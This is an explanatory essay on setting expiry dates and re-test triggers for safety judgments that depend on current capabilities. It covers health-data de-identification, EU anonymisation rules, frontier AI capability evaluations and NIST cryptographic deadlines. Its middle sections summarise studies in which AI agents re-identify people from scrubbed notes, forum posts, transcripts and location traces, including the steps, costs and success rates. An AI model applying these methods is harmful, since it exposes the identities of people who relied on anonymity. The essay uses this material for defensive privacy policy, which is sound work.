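# Setting expiry dates and re-test triggers for safety judgments that depend on current capabilities

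## What it means for a safety judgment to go out of date

Some safety judgments hold only against what attackers, computers or AI models can do at the time. Anonymised medical data, encryption and AI models all rest on such judgments, which can become false even if the thing judged has not changed. The two main ways for the people who issue these judgments to deal with this are to set an expiry date or to name in advance the events that will oblige them to test again.

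Suppose a hospital wanted to share its doctors' notes with a university in 2016. Staff removed the names, addresses, birth dates and record numbers, and a statistician signed an opinion that the university's researchers could not tell which patient a note described. The file stayed unchanged for ten years. In 2026 one of the researchers gives the notes to an AI agent, which is a language model (a program that has learned to read and write from a huge body of text) with access to the web. From one note the agent extracts a rare diagnosis, a hobby the doctor mentioned in passing and a hint about the patient's neighbourhood, then searches for people who fit all three and returns a name. Linking a record without names back to the person it describes is called re-identification.

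The details of this hospital are invented, but in *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about notes from a large New York hospital. They argue that US policy accepts removing listed identifiers as a proxy for anonymity, while "advancing technology continuously degrades that proxy's validity".

The statistician's opinion was a frontier-dependent judgment, which is a finding of safety that can become false because the capability frontier moves, even if the thing judged stays the same. The capability frontier is the most that the best available models, machines or attackers can do at a given time.

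The judgment that a hospital's scrubbed file is safe can go out of date without any fault in the file, so re-testing it means checking what recipients can now do with the file. With most safety certificates, the fault is in the object itself, such as a frayed lift cable or the wrong brake pads, and an inspector can find it by examining the object. Judgments like the hospital's also fail together, whereas lifts wear out one at a time. A tool that can recover what one hospital scrubbed can probably do the same to every other hospital's file that was scrubbed with the same method.

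A newer tool sometimes shows that a judgment was never true. At Texas Children's Hospital, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had language models review notes that trained annotators had already marked up, and the models found local identifiers that the annotators had missed (*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*). Strictly speaking, this is the discovery of an old mistake rather than an expiry, but the same re-test catches both, and the hospital has to act either way.

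### The six parts of the judgment

A full statement of a frontier-dependent judgment includes the claim, the reference capability, the margin, the term, the triggers and the consequence of lapse. The 2016 opinion, like many real ones, spelled out only some of these.

The claim is narrower than the word "anonymous" suggests. In the United States, its wording comes from the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health-insurance law. An expert must determine that the risk is "very small" that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The federal health department, HHS, sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and its guidance cautions that a risk assessed in one environment may not carry over to the same data in another. The claim therefore concerns a dataset, a particular recipient and the other information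 that recipient can obtain. The law also offers a second route, Safe Harbor, under which the hospital removes eighteen listed kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify anyone. Jiang and colleagues criticise this route. Because a fixed list doesn't describe an attacker, it is hard to say when the list is no longer good enough.

The reference capability is the level of attacker or model ability that a judgment assumes. HHS gives three conditions for linking a record to a person: the record must be distinctive, some other source must attach names to the same details, and there must be a way to match the two. The distinctive details are in the file, but the naming source and the means of matching are outside it, and both can get better or cheaper. HHS points out that North Carolina gave away its voter registration list while Wisconsin charged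 more than $15,000, so the same data could be riskier to share in North Carolina. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that anonymity used to hold because re-identification was costly, not because it was impossible.

Our statistician assumed a researcher with ordinary software and a voter list who would be unwilling to read thousands of notes by hand. An AI agent can now read them instead. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen and Carlini, 2026) concludes that people who write online under pseudonyms can no longer count on this sort of practical obscurity, and that threat models need rethinking.

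A safety judgment should specify whether it assumes the best tool in existence or the best tool a likely attacker can obtain. Commercial face-recognition software can match a brain scan to a photograph of the same person, because a scan of the head includes the face. Microsoft has restricted access to its face-recognition service. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) therefore examined what an attacker could do with free software alone.

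The margin is the distance between the tested or assumed capability and the level at which the judgment fails. Suppose a recipient with the tools of 2016 could narrow any note down to a group of 50 patients, so that a random guess within the group had a 0.02 chance of being right, and the hospital tolerates a risk of 0.09, or about one in 11. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites this threshold, which comes from Ontario's privacy commissioner, alongside a similar example in which a healthcare provider tests each note against a simulated attacker before releasing it. The margin here is the difference between a group of 50 and a group of 11. If a new tool can infer which of five equally likely boroughs the patient lives in, the group shrinks to 10, the risk rises to 0.10, and the judgment is false.

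The same calculation can be done in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the group. The hospital had a margin of log₂(50/11), about 2.2 bits, and the borough supplies log₂(5), about 2.3 bits. This calculation favors the hospital because it assumes the attacker guesses blindly within the group, and an attacker who can rank the candidates needs less information.

The term is the fixed period after which a judgment lapses unless someone renews it. The 2016 opinion had no term, and HIPAA did not require one, although HHS notes that some experts issue time-limited certifications. If the statistician had set a three-year term, the hospital would have had to ask the question again in 2019.

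A trigger is an event or measurement that requires a new assessment before the term ends. For the hospital, suitable triggers might include a new public register that covers its patients, or a demonstration that software can identify people from scrubbed notes. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research programme that collects brain scans, responded to such an event. According to *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4*, its leadership approved software that removes the face from each scan because advances in face recognition had raised the risk of re-identification.

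The last part is the consequence of lapse, which is what people must do, or stop doing, once the judgment no longer stands. A lapsed judgment may still be true. HHS states that data may still be adequately de-identified when a certification runs out, and that the end of the period does not imply that copies already shared have become unsafe. The hospital must, however, have an expert examine future releases to the same recipient. The copies already at the university are an irreversible release, meaning publication that cannot be undone.

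### Frontier models, evaluations and capability thresholds

The same six parts apply to AI systems, but some terms need defining. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so a model can lose that label without changing.

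An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. This definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes how the industry body's member companies test for dangerous abilities. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer can mark quickly. In others, novices attempt the steps of a dangerous task in simulation, with and without the model's help. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to perform at its best.

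A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes them as capabilities at which a model without mitigations may pose unacceptable risk to society. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer may pause the model's release or further development until sufficient mitigations are in place.

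A rule-out is a conclusion by testers that a model lacks the dangerous capability, which here means that it cannot give that kind of help. The reference capability is the ability the testers managed to bring out of the model, and the margin is the distance between that ability and the threshold. Some rule-outs depend on earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer shows that a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model it had already considered safe enough to release. This saves a lot of work, but if the finding about the older model goes out of date, so does the finding about the newer one.

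### Three ways to lose validity

The hospital's judgment failed because the attacker improved. The statistician's test may have been sound for 2016, but ordinary recipients became more capable than the test assumed. Ciphers fail the same way as machines get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. Since nobody can count on attackers getting weaker again, defenders have to strengthen the protection by removing more information from the next batch of notes or moving to a stronger cipher.

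A safety judgment can also go out of date because the system it covers becomes more capable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Users therefore get the same model that was tested, and the test result holds until the next version. Continual learning would end this, because the weights would keep changing during use. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then, over six months, learns about exploiting software flaws from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It notes that, as of January 2026, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models.

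A safety judgment about a self-modifying model doesn't fit neatly within the definition of a frontier-dependent judgment, because the model itself changes, even though nobody decided to change it. A judgment about a model with frozen weights fits better when the model can do more because somebody has connected it to new tools or found better ways to instruct it. In both cases the judgment describes a weaker system than the one people are using, and the solution is to test the current system in its current surroundings.

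Finally, a safety judgment can go out of date because the test behind it stops being informative. For some years AI companies argued that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release, and they used low test scores to show that it couldn't. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains how this argument fails once models approach the maximum score, a condition known as saturation. If a model scores high on a biology quiz, the quiz can no longer serve as evidence that the model couldn't help someone make a weapon. The model may well still be unable to, but the developer has lost its grounds for believing so. A rule that only requires the same test every year would give no protection in this case. The developer needs a harder test or a different argument, for instance that safeguards would hold even if the model were capable.

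### A date or an event

Anyone who issues a frontier-dependent judgment has to decide what will trigger a review. A fixed date fits in a contract, takes no expertise to apply, and works even if nobody is following the field, but it does not change in response to events. Suppose the hospital sends the university a new batch of notes every month under a 36-month term, and a capable re-identification tool appears in month five. The hospital will make 31 more releases before the review is due. If no such tool appears, the hospital will pay for a new assessment that it may not have needed.

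A trigger could have stopped those releases in month six, but only if someone at the hospital had noticed the tool and recognised it as the kind of event on the list. An attacker with a private method has good reason to keep it secret. Researchers may publish a new technique in a field that hospital privacy officers don't follow. Progress can also come in small steps that together use up the margin, even though no single step looks like an event.

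The two devices also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under a term, the judgment lapses and whoever wants to keep relying on it has to make the case again, while under a trigger it continues and the work falls to whoever doubts it. This is a good reason to use both, with the date as a backstop for events that everyone missed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks AI evaluators to do both, by reporting how long their results are likely to hold and defining in advance what would require a new evaluation.

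## How experts put a time limit on the finding that data is anonymous

Some American experts put an end date on their findings that health data is anonymous, although HIPAA doesn't require it. To choose the date, an expert has to forecast what attackers will be able to do, and the forecast can only be as good as the expert's account of what attackers can do now.

No specific degree or licence is required to be an expert for this purpose. If HHS investigates a hospital, it reviews the expert's training and experience, and it can ask to see the written methods and results behind the finding. The expert usually works in rounds, estimating how easily the recipient could identify patients, recommending changes to the data, making the ones the hospital accepts, and then measuring the risk again. The goal is to reduce the risk to "very small", as the Privacy Rule requires, and the expert decides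 what number that means for the recipient.

An expert can certify two versions of the same data, such as one with detailed locations and rough ages and another with rough locations and exact ages, after checking that nobody could merge them. This check also depends on current capabilities, because merging tools improve.

### Which details could lead to a name

The expert ranks the details in a record by how likely they are to identify the patient. HHS suggests looking at replicability, data-source availability and distinguishability.

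A detail is replicable if it stays the same wherever someone records it, as a birth date does. A blood glucose reading differs from one test to the next, so an attacker who finds a reading elsewhere has nothing to match it with.

Data-source availability means whether a source outside the hospital records the same detail with a name, and who can access that source. Birth, death and marriage registers contain names and dates and are often public, but laboratory results seldom leave the healthcare system with a name attached.

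Distinguishability depends on how many people share the same details. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code single out over 50%.

A detail is most dangerous when it scores high on all of these. The number of minutes between two doses of a drug might be unique to one patient in a hospital, but hardly anyone has a list that links such intervals to names.

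The three properties change at different rates. A birth date will be as replicable in 2036 as it is now, and the distinguishability of a column of ages changes about as slowly as the population does. Availability can change overnight if a county puts a register online or a company leaks its customer file. An expert choosing an end date for a table is therefore mostly guessing about future data sources. Choosing one for doctors' notes is harder, since nobody can list in advance every detail that a better reader might find in them.

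### Counting the people a record could describe

If the risk is too high, the expert can delete a value, make it vaguer, or replace it with a nearby false one (statisticians call these suppression, generalisation and perturbation). One way to check the result is k-anonymity, which requires every released record to correspond to at least k people on the features a recipient could use. HHS illustrates it with four invented patients:

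| Diagnosis | Original age, sex and ZIP code | Released age, sex and ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15, male, 00000 | Under 30, blank, 0000* |
| Influenza | 21, female, 00001 | Under 30, blank, 0000* |
| Broken arm | 36, male, 10000 | Over 30, blank, 1000* |
| Acid reflux | 91, female, 10001 | Over 30, blank, 1000* |

In the original, every row has a different combination of age, sex and ZIP code, so k is 1. Anyone with a list of names, ages, sexes and ZIP codes could name all four patients. In the released version, each row has the same combination as one other row, so k is 2. An attacker who knows that a certain 21-year-old is in the file can't tell whether she has influenza or diabetes.

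A group of two gives very little protection. HHS uses it only as an illustration and sets no universal value for k. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the big public insurance programmes, for example, suppresses any table cell that describes fewer than 11 patients. This gives about the same risk as Ontario's threshold of 0.09.

*PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of a medical AI system whose parts exchange messages about patients, applies that cut-off to free text. A language model acts as the attacker. It reads all the messages sent to specialists during a visit, extracts details such as demographics, vital signs and the presenting complaint, and looks them up in a de-identified register of 425,087 emergency visits by 205,504 patients. If ten or fewer patients match, the patient counts as re-identifiable. Because k depends on how much the attacking model can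 extract, a better model can produce a lower k from the same messages.

The same is true of tables. Let Q be the set of features that a recipient can match on, and k(Q) the size of the smallest group of people who share the same values for everything in Q. Adding a feature to Q can split a group but can't merge two groups, so k(Q) can only stay the same or fall. In the table above, Q was age, sex and ZIP code. Suppose the local paper then reports that a 36-year-old resident broke his arm at a charity football match. The recipient can now match on diagnosis too, so only one person fits the broken-arm row, and k drops from 2 to 1 even though the table hasn't changed.

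(k-anonymity also has a weakness that has nothing to do with time. If both patients under 30 had diabetes, an attacker would learn the diagnosis of either one without knowing which row was whose.)

Experts can leave a safety margin by making cautious assumptions. HHS describes a file with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. An expert who has no population figures assumes that he is the only one and recommends removing his record. The hospital loses a usable record, but the finding starts with more margin to use up before its end date.

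### What an end date does under HIPAA

According to HHS, an expert who sets a time limit assesses how computing power and access to data sources are likely to change, then picks a period during which the data should stay reasonably protected. The HHS guidance gives no typical period, even as an example. Two competent experts could choose two years and five years for the same file, and both would be following the guidance.

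A lapse affects only the hospital's future releases, not files it has already sent. This is reasonable up to a point, because the expert chose the date in advance and it may arrive without anything having happened. It also reflects a limit of HIPAA, whose Privacy Rule doesn't restrict the use or disclosure of data once it counts as de-identified, including old copies held by a university. But the data comes back under the rule if the hospital or its contractor identifies someone in a file it still holds.

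A hospital can fill part of this gap with a data use agreement, though HIPAA doesn't require one. The agreement can forbid the recipient to re-identify anyone, and it could presumably also require deletion on the end date.

Safe Harbor, HIPAA's fixed-list route, has no end date either, but one item on the list depends on current census data. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Under the 2000 census, 17 prefixes failed this test, and HHS tells hospitals not to rely on that list of prefixes once newer figures are out. Safe Harbor has no trigger like this population test for changes in what attackers can do.

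According to HHS, knowing about re-identification studies doesn't by itself give a hospital the "actual knowledge" that rules out Safe Harbor, because the hospital needn't presume that every recipient can re-identify patients. The hospital would have actual knowledge if someone told it that the particular recipient had an algorithm for identifying the patients.

That distinction made sense when re-identification required a specialist. In 2026 almost any recipient can pay to use a language model that searches the web, and it is unclear whether this counts as a readily available way to identify patients. For now, a hospital can keep releasing data under Safe Harbor even if it has read every new study of re-identification attacks, because knowing about those studies does not by itself end its protection.

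### Europe's draft rules on data that stops being anonymous

Under European law, data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how organisations should apply this test. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. Organisations must consider the cost and time of obtaining extra information, the technology available, and "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". They must therefore look ahead when they first make the finding, whereas under HIPAA some experts choose to do so.

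The EDPB also considers more kinds of attacker than a HIPAA expert, who assesses the anticipated recipient. Its list includes rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies where circumstances make them relevant. The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motivation can change. It accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures. Recipients who lack the skill to identify anyone still count as able to do so if they could easily hire someone with that skill.

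Organisations can do the assessment in two ways. In the contextual approach, they work out what each relevant holder of the data could do to re-identify people, which follows the legal test closely. In the simplified approach, they ignore the differences between holders and ask whether re-identification is possible with anyone's means. The simplified approach can be stricter than the law, but its findings should last longer because they don't become false when a less capable recipient catches up with a more capable one. The EDPB recommends "adequate safety margins" for the contextual approach, so that findings stay valid as capabilities grow, but it doesn't say how large the margins should be.

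The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be anonymous for one party and personal data for another. The finding that it is anonymous can also expire at different times for different holders, so a single end date for the whole dataset would have to be the earliest of those times.

The biggest difference from the American guidance concerns old data. The EDPB expects re-identification to become more likely over time as techniques improve and more information becomes available. Once the likelihood is no longer insignificant, data that used to be anonymous counts as personal again, and whoever controls it is accountable for how they process it. A European university's ten-year-old anonymised patient notes could therefore come back under data protection law even if the university has done nothing new with them.

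Even so, the draft sets no fixed term. It recommends periodic reassessment as good practice, where possible and appropriate. The EDPB adds in a footnote that anyone who found a dataset anonymous under the previous official opinion, from 2014, isn't expected to assess it again because of the new guidelines. This is hard to reconcile with the rule about data becoming personal again. Findings from 2014 or 2015 are the most likely to be out of date, and the people who made them are excused from checking, but they remain accountable if the data has become identifiable.

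The EDPB mentions events that could change the finding, such as a security incident that exposes information the finding relied on keeping secret, or a leak that gives somebody a new dataset to link with. It also predicts that agentic AI will reduce the time and cost of re-identification, but it does not make a new AI model a reason to reassess.

The draft will replace the 2014 opinion only once the board has finalised it, and its passages on margins and reassessment could still change. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The German law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) expected many submissions because EU lawmakers were also discussing the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that bears on the definition of personal data.

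### What an attack costs now

Researchers have started to measure the fall in cost that the EDPB predicts. Lermen and Carlini selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check the results. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

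In another experiment, closer to what a HIPAA expert means by linkage, Lermen and Carlini started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They required 99% precision and measured recall, the share of people matched correctly. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, reached 0.1%. A search for accounts whose summaries resembled the LinkedIn profile reached 4.4%. Adding language-model reasoning about the 100 closest candidates raised recall to 45.1%.

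Lermen and Carlini caution that their test profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page evidently aren't hiding, so recall would probably be lower for anyone more careful. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less, because a well-calibrated attacker would decline to answer in hard cases.

A person is much easier to re-identify when there is more text to match. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, Lermen and Carlini split each person's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% for those with ten or more. For a hospital, this suggests that a patient with a long file may lose protection years before a patient with a single short note.

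Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from location data of the kind that brokers buy from phone apps. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and work addresses, adding some invented leisure stops as noise. The agents worked out where each person lived, looked up the building in a federal register, searched public directories for residents and then checked the best candidate against other sources. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per attempt. The researchers judged that public sources were enough to identify 25 of the 43, so the agents found 18 of a possible 25.

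For comparison, Thees and colleagues cite a 2007 study that used a phone directory to identify about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS tracks. The Swiss sample is small, the traces are simulated, and the agents depended on a good national building register, so their success rate may not hold elsewhere. People listed in a public residential register were easier to find, so the risk depends on local data sources, just as patient data is riskier to share in a state with a free voter list.

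Compared with a human investigator, AI mainly lowers the cost of identifying people. These results don't prove that it can identify people whom nobody could identify before. Lermen and Carlini say that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the change is in the cost. The Swiss researchers worked out by hand which volunteers were identifiable, though they knew the answers and didn't time themselves against the agents. AI does have a new ability compared with earlier software, because a language model can work from ordinary prose, whereas the Netflix-style method needed neat columns of data.

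A determination can become false just because attempts get cheaper, since it depends on what a recipient would bother to do. An attacker who only wants money will try a record if p × v is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, v is what a name is worth to them and c is the cost of an attempt. In the Swiss study p was 18/43, or about 0.42, and c was $2.24, so the attack pays if a name is worth more than about $5.35. If a human investigator offered the same odds for $500, a name would have to be worth about $1,200. These two studies weaken the assumption that linking records takes too much skilled labour to be worth it for an ordinary person.

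### How fast the same text became easier to attack

An expert choosing an end date would like to see the same test repeated on successive models. Wen and Li (2026) come close to this in *AgentDoxx*. They had a language model write 822 interview transcripts, each based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked a range of AI models to identify the interviewees.

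On a subset of 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% with the help of web search. GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1%. Nobody would have certified the data as anonymous based on the earlier result, but the increase shows how much capabilities can change before a certification expires. A two-year term that began in April 2025 would still have had nine months left when the newer model came out.

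The comparison needs some care because Wen and Li drew the 143 transcripts from those that at least one model had already identified. On the full set of 822, the best models identified about 48%. The people behind the transcripts all had a public presence, so even the 48% figure doesn't estimate the rate for the general population. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model for its day, which may explain some of the gap. Extra reasoning time explains only a little of it, since GPT-5.6 Terra still reached 86.0% with its reasoning turned off.

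The study also casts doubt on the standard fixes. Wen and Li ran software that masks names, places and similar items, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the 143 transcripts. The clue was often an ordinary phrase, such as a job description next to a project and a time span. Perturbation, which replaces true details with plausible false ones, worked better and cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. But several of the models that reason before answering detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person. An expert who relies on perturbation assumes that an attacker will believe the altered details.

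Three models whose weights anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the full set without web search, using what they had learned about these people in training. This complicates the assessment of data sources, where the expert asks which registers the recipient could obtain. Some of that information is now in the model itself, so cutting off the recipient's internet access wouldn't remove it, and a hospital has no simple way to find out which of its patients the model has information about.

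### Whether health data is different

A defender of HIPAA could reply, mostly correctly, that hardly any of this involved properly de-identified health data. The Hacker News users and the people behind the transcripts had all put their identities online. A GPS trace would fail Safe Harbor, which requires hospitals that use it to remove nearly all locations smaller than a state and any date more exact than the year. Health details also make poor search terms, because few public sources list people by their blood results.

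Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test on medical text. They took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients, removed the listed identifiers with standard software, and trained a language model to guess six facts from what was left: the patient's sex, neighbourhood, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. The model got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers then used the guesses to narrow down the hospital's patient list and picked someone at random from the remaining group. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common values.

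A 0.34% chance is far below the 9% that Ontario tolerates, and a real attacker probably wouldn't have a complete list of the hospital's patients, as the one in the study did. But 0.34% is an average, and a patient with a rare disease may be much more exposed. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, an attacker would identify roughly 170 people in a research database of about 50,000 patients. The study's attack is also weaker than it could be, because it picks randomly among the candidates, while a real attacker could use social media to choose between them.

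The result also depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, which did better than chance after training on as few as 1,000 notes. Their result is better evidence of what was possible in 2018 than of what an AI agent can do in 2026. In the invented case of the hospital that certified its notes in 2016, a three-year term would have run out a year after BERT appeared, in time for an expert to run much the same test. The assumption that deleting a value removes the information is at risk because the rest of the note may still imply it.

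A determination also assumes that the identifiers were successfully removed. Palacios and colleagues checked this on 100 notes from a children's cancer service. One purpose-built tool caught 75.9% of the identifiers that human annotators had marked, though it ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. The best language model caught 96.0%. An expert also reviewed 49 of the 414 items that only the models had flagged, and all 49 were real identifiers. Better models therefore help the hospital as well as the attacker, and the hospital can use them at renewal to scrub the next batch more thoroughly.

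Patients have been re-identified from health data without AI. Palacios and colleagues recall a case in Washington State where news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to hospital discharge records that had no names or addresses. The records did include the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician, and a cautious expert might have made some of these details less specific. Still, the case shows that the risk from a local news story about a broken arm is real.

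Demonstrations on patients are rare partly because researchers try not to harm the people they study. Lermen and Carlini chose not to run their attack on any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, but they tried it on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. By their own manual check, the agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 people they targeted. The interviews aren't health data, but whoever redacted them believed they were safe to publish.

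The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply a 67% or 95% success rate to hospital records, but a weaker reason to set a long term. A table of age bands, large regions and laboratory values is protected mainly because no public source lists the same values next to names. The new attacks leave that protection mostly intact, and a term of several years seems defensible if a new public register would trigger an earlier review. Free-text notes, however, contain jobs, hobbies and family events, which are the kind of detail that agents have learned to search for. It is hard to see how an expert in 2026 could vouch for the anonymity of such notes several years ahead.

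For notes, a hospital could instead use a current agent to test a sample of each monthly batch before release, at a few dollars per note. Under the EDPB's draft, a technique counts as successful even if it works on only one person in the dataset, so one confident, correct identification would be a sensible reason to hold the batch back. But the agent's searches would send details about patients to a search engine, so the hospital would need a private index of public sources or a contract with the search provider.

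## How cryptographic algorithms are given retirement dates years ahead

HHS lets each expert decide when a de-identification finding expires. In cryptography, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decides which algorithms US federal agencies may use for unclassified information, and it sets the retirement dates that apply to every agency, sometimes more than a decade ahead. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces NIST's timetable and shows that NIST was already planning to retire a whole class of algorithms at the end of 2030.

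### Security strength in bits

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a long number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), defines an algorithm as having s bits of security strength if breaking it takes about 2^s operations. The simplest attack is to try every key. A 3-bit key has 8 possible values and a 4-bit key has 16, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Going from 112 bits to 128 multiplies the work by 2^16, or 65,536.

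A key's strength in bits is often much lower than its length. RSA, a widely used algorithm, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and factoring is much faster than guessing keys one by one. NIST's timetable therefore rates a 2,048-bit RSA key at only 112 bits of strength. Reaching 128 bits of strength needs a 3,072-bit RSA key, but only a 128-bit key with the cipher AES-128.

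To estimate an algorithm's lifetime from its strength, we need to assume how much computing an attacker can do now and how fast that will grow. If the attacker can perform 2^a operations today and this amount doubles every d years, an algorithm with s bits of strength lasts d × (s − a) years. Suppose, for illustration, that the strongest attacker in 2026 can perform 2^90 operations on one target, and that this doubles every two years. A 112-bit algorithm then lasts 2 × 22 = 44 years, until 2070, and a 128-bit algorithm lasts until 2102. If the doubling takes only one year, the dates become 2048 and 2064. A mathematical shortcut that makes the attack about 1,000 times faster removes 10 bits of strength, which makes both dates 20 years earlier in the two-year case.

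The growth rate is also a guess. A contributor to the online discussion *Deprecation timeline for quantum-vulnerable cryptography* noted that experts disagree about when Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, will stop. They suggested that NIST could just write "> 2060" for algorithms about as strong as AES-128.

NIST's old dates were more cautious than my illustrative attacker would require. NIST fully accepted 80-bit algorithms through 2010 and planned to accept 112-bit ones through 2030. Adding 32 bits in 20 years would keep pace with an attacker whose computing power doubled every seven and a half months. NIST was considering more than faster machines, though. In a talk on the move away from 80 bits, NIST's Roginsky also mentioned advances in factoring and attacks on SHA-1, an algorithm used in digital signatures.

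### What NIST allows after an algorithm weakens

NIST has separate rules for protecting new data, by encrypting or signing it, and for processing data that somebody protected earlier, by decrypting it or checking the signature. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, define the statuses an algorithm can have:

| Status | Protecting new data | Reading or checking old data |
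|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deprecated | Allowed if the data's owner has examined the risk and decides to go ahead | Allowed |
| Disallowed | Forbidden | See legacy use |
| Legacy use | Forbidden | Allowed, but by default with no more trust than unprotected data |

Deprecation gives users a warning period before an algorithm is disallowed. The 80-bit algorithms were deprecated from 2011 through 2013, and from 2014 agencies could no longer use them to protect anything new. An owner who finds the risk too high for a particular application has to treat the algorithm as disallowed there, even before the general cutoff date.

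NIST allows decryption with an old cipher for longer than encryption because people still need their archives. An agency with twenty years of files under Triple DES, an older cipher that NIST no longer allows for encryption, would lose access to them if it also had to stop decrypting. A ban on decryption would not protect the files either, because, as Barker and Roginsky explain, the risk from weak encryption exists whether or not an authorised user opens them. They recommend telling users that confidentiality has been lost and replacing any secrets, such as passwords, that may have leaked.

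Old signatures carry a different risk, because someone who can break the algorithm today can forge a signature and backdate it to when the algorithm was sound. Barker and Roginsky therefore advise treating old signatures as invalid in most cases. They describe a possible exception when the signature's owner can show, for instance from local log files, that nobody has altered it since before the algorithm lost its approval.

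### The 2030 and 2035 dates

Bits of strength measure resistance to attacks by ordinary computers. A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a large enough one could break today's public-key algorithms with a method called Shor's algorithm, though nobody has built one that large. These public-key algorithms, which include RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve algorithms, let two computers set up a secure connection without sharing a secret beforehand. Ciphers like AES, in which both sides already hold the same key, are much less vulnerable, and NIST doesn't expect to replace them.

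NIST had planned to move everyone from 112-bit to 128-bit security on 1 January 2031. For public-key algorithms, agencies would have had to migrate twice, first to longer keys and then to post-quantum algorithms, which should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. In 2024 Barker and Roginsky proposed skipping the first migration and letting agencies keep using 112-bit public-key algorithms after 2030, at their own risk, while they installed the post-quantum replacements. The proposal relied on a judgment that 112-bit security was in no imminent danger. It included a trigger that would require agencies to move to 128 bits if attacks at the 112-bit level became viable.

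The November 2024 draft by Moody and colleagues also set an end date for the stronger public-key algorithms. The date applied to RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, whose dates the standards body NAESB reproduced, and to the Diffie-Hellman family, which appears in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*. NIST published the final version, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), on 27 October 2026.

| Strength of public-key algorithm | Timetable in 2012 | Draft of 2024 | Final report of 2026 |
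|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits (such as RSA-2048) | Disallowed after 2030 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128 bits or more (such as RSA-3072) | No end date | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

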